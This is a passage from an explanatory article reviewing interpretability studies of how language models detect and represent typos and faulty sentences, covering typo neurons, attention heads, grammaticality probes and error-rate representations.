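| Gemma 2 2B, one typo | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, clean | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one typo | 94% | 93% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, clean | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, one typo | 96% | 96% | 85% |

The typo neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but they matter for all text. Switching them off lowered scores by an average of 12.5 percentage points on text with a typo and 12.9 points on clean text across the ten models. Only three of the Qwen models lost noticeably more on the text with typos. The researchers conclude that these neurons also process general features of grammar and word structure. This makes sense if a model processes "youneg" with much the same mechanisms that it uses for rare words and unfamiliar endings.

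A neuron that responds to typos doesn't necessarily help repair them. It may be active because the typo disrupted it, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

### Early, middle and late layers

All ten models had many typo neurons in the middle three fifths of their layers. The Gemma models also had many in the first fifth, while the Llama and Qwen models had many in the last fifth. Earlier research suggests that the first layers combine tokens into words, the middle layers use the wider context, and the last layers turn the result into a prediction of one token. *Investigating Neurons and Heads* therefore proposes that the early and late layers handle typos using nearby letters and tokens, and that the middle layers work out the intended word from the rest of the text.

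This division of work is a plausible interpretation, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because the researchers switched off the typo neurons in all layers together. They also compared typos that Gemma models handled correctly with typos that led to a wrong answer. In all three Gemma models, the correctly handled cases had more typo neurons in the layers just before the middle. In the two larger models, the cases with wrong answers had more in the first layers, so some of those neurons may contribute to the errors.

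Other experiments give better evidence for the role of the early layers. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes an "inner lexicon" that models use to recognize a whole word from its pieces. It doesn't cover every word, since 23% of multi-token words never became readable from the internal state at their last token. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) examined correctly spelled text split into single characters. Blocking attention between the characters of a word in the first five layers made the models recover fewer whole words internally.

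Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tracked the effect of an error from layer to layer. They ran a model on corrupted text, replaced its internal state at one position with the state from the clean text, and measured how much the score of the right answer changed. Their main test model had ten layers and continued number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. In the first layer, a replacement at a corrupted number had about 20 times as much effect as one at a correct number. A few layers later, replacements at correct numbers had more effect, and by the end almost all the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction.

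Garg and Beck found the same general pattern in much larger language models reading English. This is roughly what we should expect if a model reads through an error. By the late layers, the damaged word's effect on the answer has already moved to other positions, so the model can continue sensibly without writing out the corrected word.

### The search for typo heads

*Investigating Neurons and Heads* also looked for attention heads that behave differently when there is a typo. The heads it found spread their attention more evenly over the context, which would help if the model needed the whole definition to interpret a misspelled word.

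The results of switching these heads off were hard to interpret. In Gemma 2 27B, accuracy on text with a typo fell from 95% to 67%, but it fell to 33% when the researchers switched off the same number of random heads. In Qwen 2.5 3B, switching off the typo heads lowered accuracy far more than switching off random ones, but again accuracy fell as much on clean text as on text with typos. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and a random selection can easily include a head that the model needs for everything.

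A small exploratory study for an introductory AI safety course got a clearer result in Llama 3.2 1B. When asked what "comptuer" means, the model answered that it was a computer. With one attention head in the first layer switched off, the model instead described it as a verb. Switching off this head had no noticeable effect on how the model handled text without typos.

The study first measured each head's importance by its effect on the average loss over a text containing typos. This was a poor measure of correction because the loss includes the misspelled words themselves, so a model can lower it by predicting "comptuer" rather than "computer". The study therefore switched to prompts that called for the corrected word and compared the model's scores for the correct word and the start of the misspelling as the next token. On this measure, only the one head in the first layer had a large effect.

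That head joins the pieces of any word the tokenizer has split, so it isn't specific to typos. *Investigating Neurons and Heads* included split words to exclude exactly this kind of component. The exploratory study also used only one small model, and its final test covered only words with their first two letters swapped and no helpful context. Garg and Beck could switch off half or even all of the heads in a single layer of their number model with little effect on accuracy. But each number was a single token, so there were no pieces to join, and the rest of the sequence usually showed what the number should have been.

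### Representing that a sentence is faulty

The internal state can also contain information that something is wrong. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a probe to distinguish well-formed sentences from faulty ones in six base models. They made faulty versions of 50,000 sentences from news and books by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. The probe used only the model's internal state at the end of the sentence.

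The researchers then tested the probe on sentences that linguists had written or collected, with more natural mistakes such as "The cats licked itself." The table compares the probe with the probability the model gave each sentence, averaged over its tokens. The score is the chance that a random well-formed sentence ranks above a random faulty one, so guessing would give 0.5. The ranges cover all six models and include statistical uncertainty.

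| Test | Probe | Sentence probability |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 0.71–0.79 | 0.58–0.62 |
| CoLA | 0.74–0.82 | 0.62–0.70 |
| SyntaxGym | 0.55–0.71 | 0.49–0.56 |

Probability does badly here because it depends on much more than grammar. People often write sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", so a good predictor should give this mistake a higher probability than many correct sentences that say something unusual. When Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical sentences, the well-formed sentence had the higher probability 75% to 80% of the time, not far below the probe's accuracy of 80% to 88%.

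The probe and the probability also make different kinds of mistakes. When both sentences were grammatical but one was implausible, such as "The actor won the battle" instead of "The actor won the award", probability did better than the probe. The two scores were weakly to moderately correlated (0.09 to 0.47). A probe trained only on English worked to some extent in other languages, including Japanese and Chinese, so it can't depend entirely on English words.

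Base models therefore represent some of the difference between a faulty sentence and an unlikely one, although their training never labels sentences as faulty. The probe is far from perfect, and its training examples contained no deliberate misspellings, so these results don't show that it would detect "doctro". The researchers also didn't test whether the models use this information to predict the next word.

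Garg and Beck did include damaged spelling, by shuffling the letters inside words. From the earliest layers, their probes distinguished corrupted prompts from clean ones with a score of 0.96 to 1.00. Predicting whether the model would fail to answer correctly was harder, and the probe for that scored about 0.78. The 10% of prompts it rated riskiest included 16% to 33% of all the failures, so a system could ask the user to check those prompts before answering.

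### Representing the right word and writing the wrong one

A model that represents the intended word may not write it, because training rewards it for predicting what the writer typed. So we should expect some models to represent a correct answer but produce a wrong one.

In *Playing Dumb*, for example, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that receives a player's rating and predicts the move such a player would make. They chose positions in which Maia-2 predicted a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. Probes could read facts about the board, such as which pieces were under threat, with about 96% accuracy, and that accuracy hardly changed with the rating.

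Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal state into a move. For the weakest players, this raised the share of best moves from 14% to 83%. The share still reached 80% when they trained the layer only on the states for the strongest players. The internal state therefore contained the information needed for a better move when the model predicted a blunder. Jiao and colleagues don't claim that language models work the same way, and Maia-2, unlike a language model, receives the player's skill as an input.

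Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found a similar gap in language models. They had models classify texts after showing them examples with wrong labels, such as positive reviews marked as negative. GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, got 37% right on average. Ignoring the layers after the 16th of its 28 raised this to 48%. With correctly labelled examples, ignoring those layers lowered accuracy only slightly, from 66% to 64%.

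Some attention heads in the late layers were copying the wrong labels. Removing five of them closed an average of 39% of the performance gap between correct and wrong examples, with almost no loss when the examples were correct. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J also grew more likely to choose the label that fitted the false pattern, which suggests it was imitating the pattern more than it was confused. The middle layers didn't contain the full answer, since 48% is still well below 66%.

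Changing a model's internal state can change how it treats an error. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, researchers found a recurring pattern in the internal state, called a feature, that was active on many kinds of mistakes in code, including a variable misspelled as "rihgt". When they strengthened the feature, the model reported an error in correct code. When they suppressed it, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without its bug, and with a slightly different prompt it rewrote the code correctly. The feature did not respond to typos in English prose.

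When a model repeats a typo, its output may not show whether it detected the error. It is therefore worth asking the model separately to check the text, because the request can bring out information that the model didn't use when it continued the text.

### Looking for the writer's error rate

An ideal predictor must also estimate how often the writer makes mistakes. A model could represent this estimate separately from the meaning of any particular word.

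The closest known equivalent is again in chess. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a model to predict the next character in records of 16 million games. Unlike Maia-2, this model never received the players' ratings, but a probe on it distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained model.

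Karvonen then subtracted the model's average internal state in games between weak players from its average in games between strong ones. Adding this difference to the model's state improved its play, and subtracting it worsened its play. The effect was largest in games that began with 20 random moves, where adding the difference raised the model's win rate against the chess program Stockfish, on a weak setting, from 17% to 43%. Karvonen suggests that the random moves had led the model to predict the play of unskilled players. This would be similar to a language model writing more typos after a badly typed opening.

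Showing the same thing for typos would require several results. A probe should estimate the writer's error rate even at a correctly spelled word, so that it isn't just detecting that the current token is unusual. Its estimate should rise after a typo and fall during a long stretch of clean text. Most importantly, artificially increasing the estimate should make a base model misspell more words after a clean context, without changing what it is writing about.

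The number of active features in a model rises with the number of typos, but it doesn't meet these conditions. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, measured it in a small model trained on simple stories that should contain no typos. As they misspelled more of the input words, the number of active features rose almost linearly, to nearly 30% above normal when every word had a typo. This model couldn't have learned that some writers make more typos than others, so the extra features are better explained as a reaction to unfamiliar text.

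Garg and Beck's probe for corrupted prompts comes somewhat closer. It used the internal state at the end of the prompt, which shows that information about earlier damage was still available there. But the probe only separated corrupted prompts from clean ones, and the researchers didn't test whether this information made the models write more errors.

None of the studies described here found a separate representation of a writer's typo rate. A model might not need one, because its attention heads could attend directly to each earlier typo, as GPT-J's late heads did when they copied wrong labels. Researchers could use Karvonen's method to look for such a representation. They would compare a base model's average internal state on carefully and carelessly typed versions of the same texts, add the difference to its internal state while it continues a clean passage, and count the misspellings.
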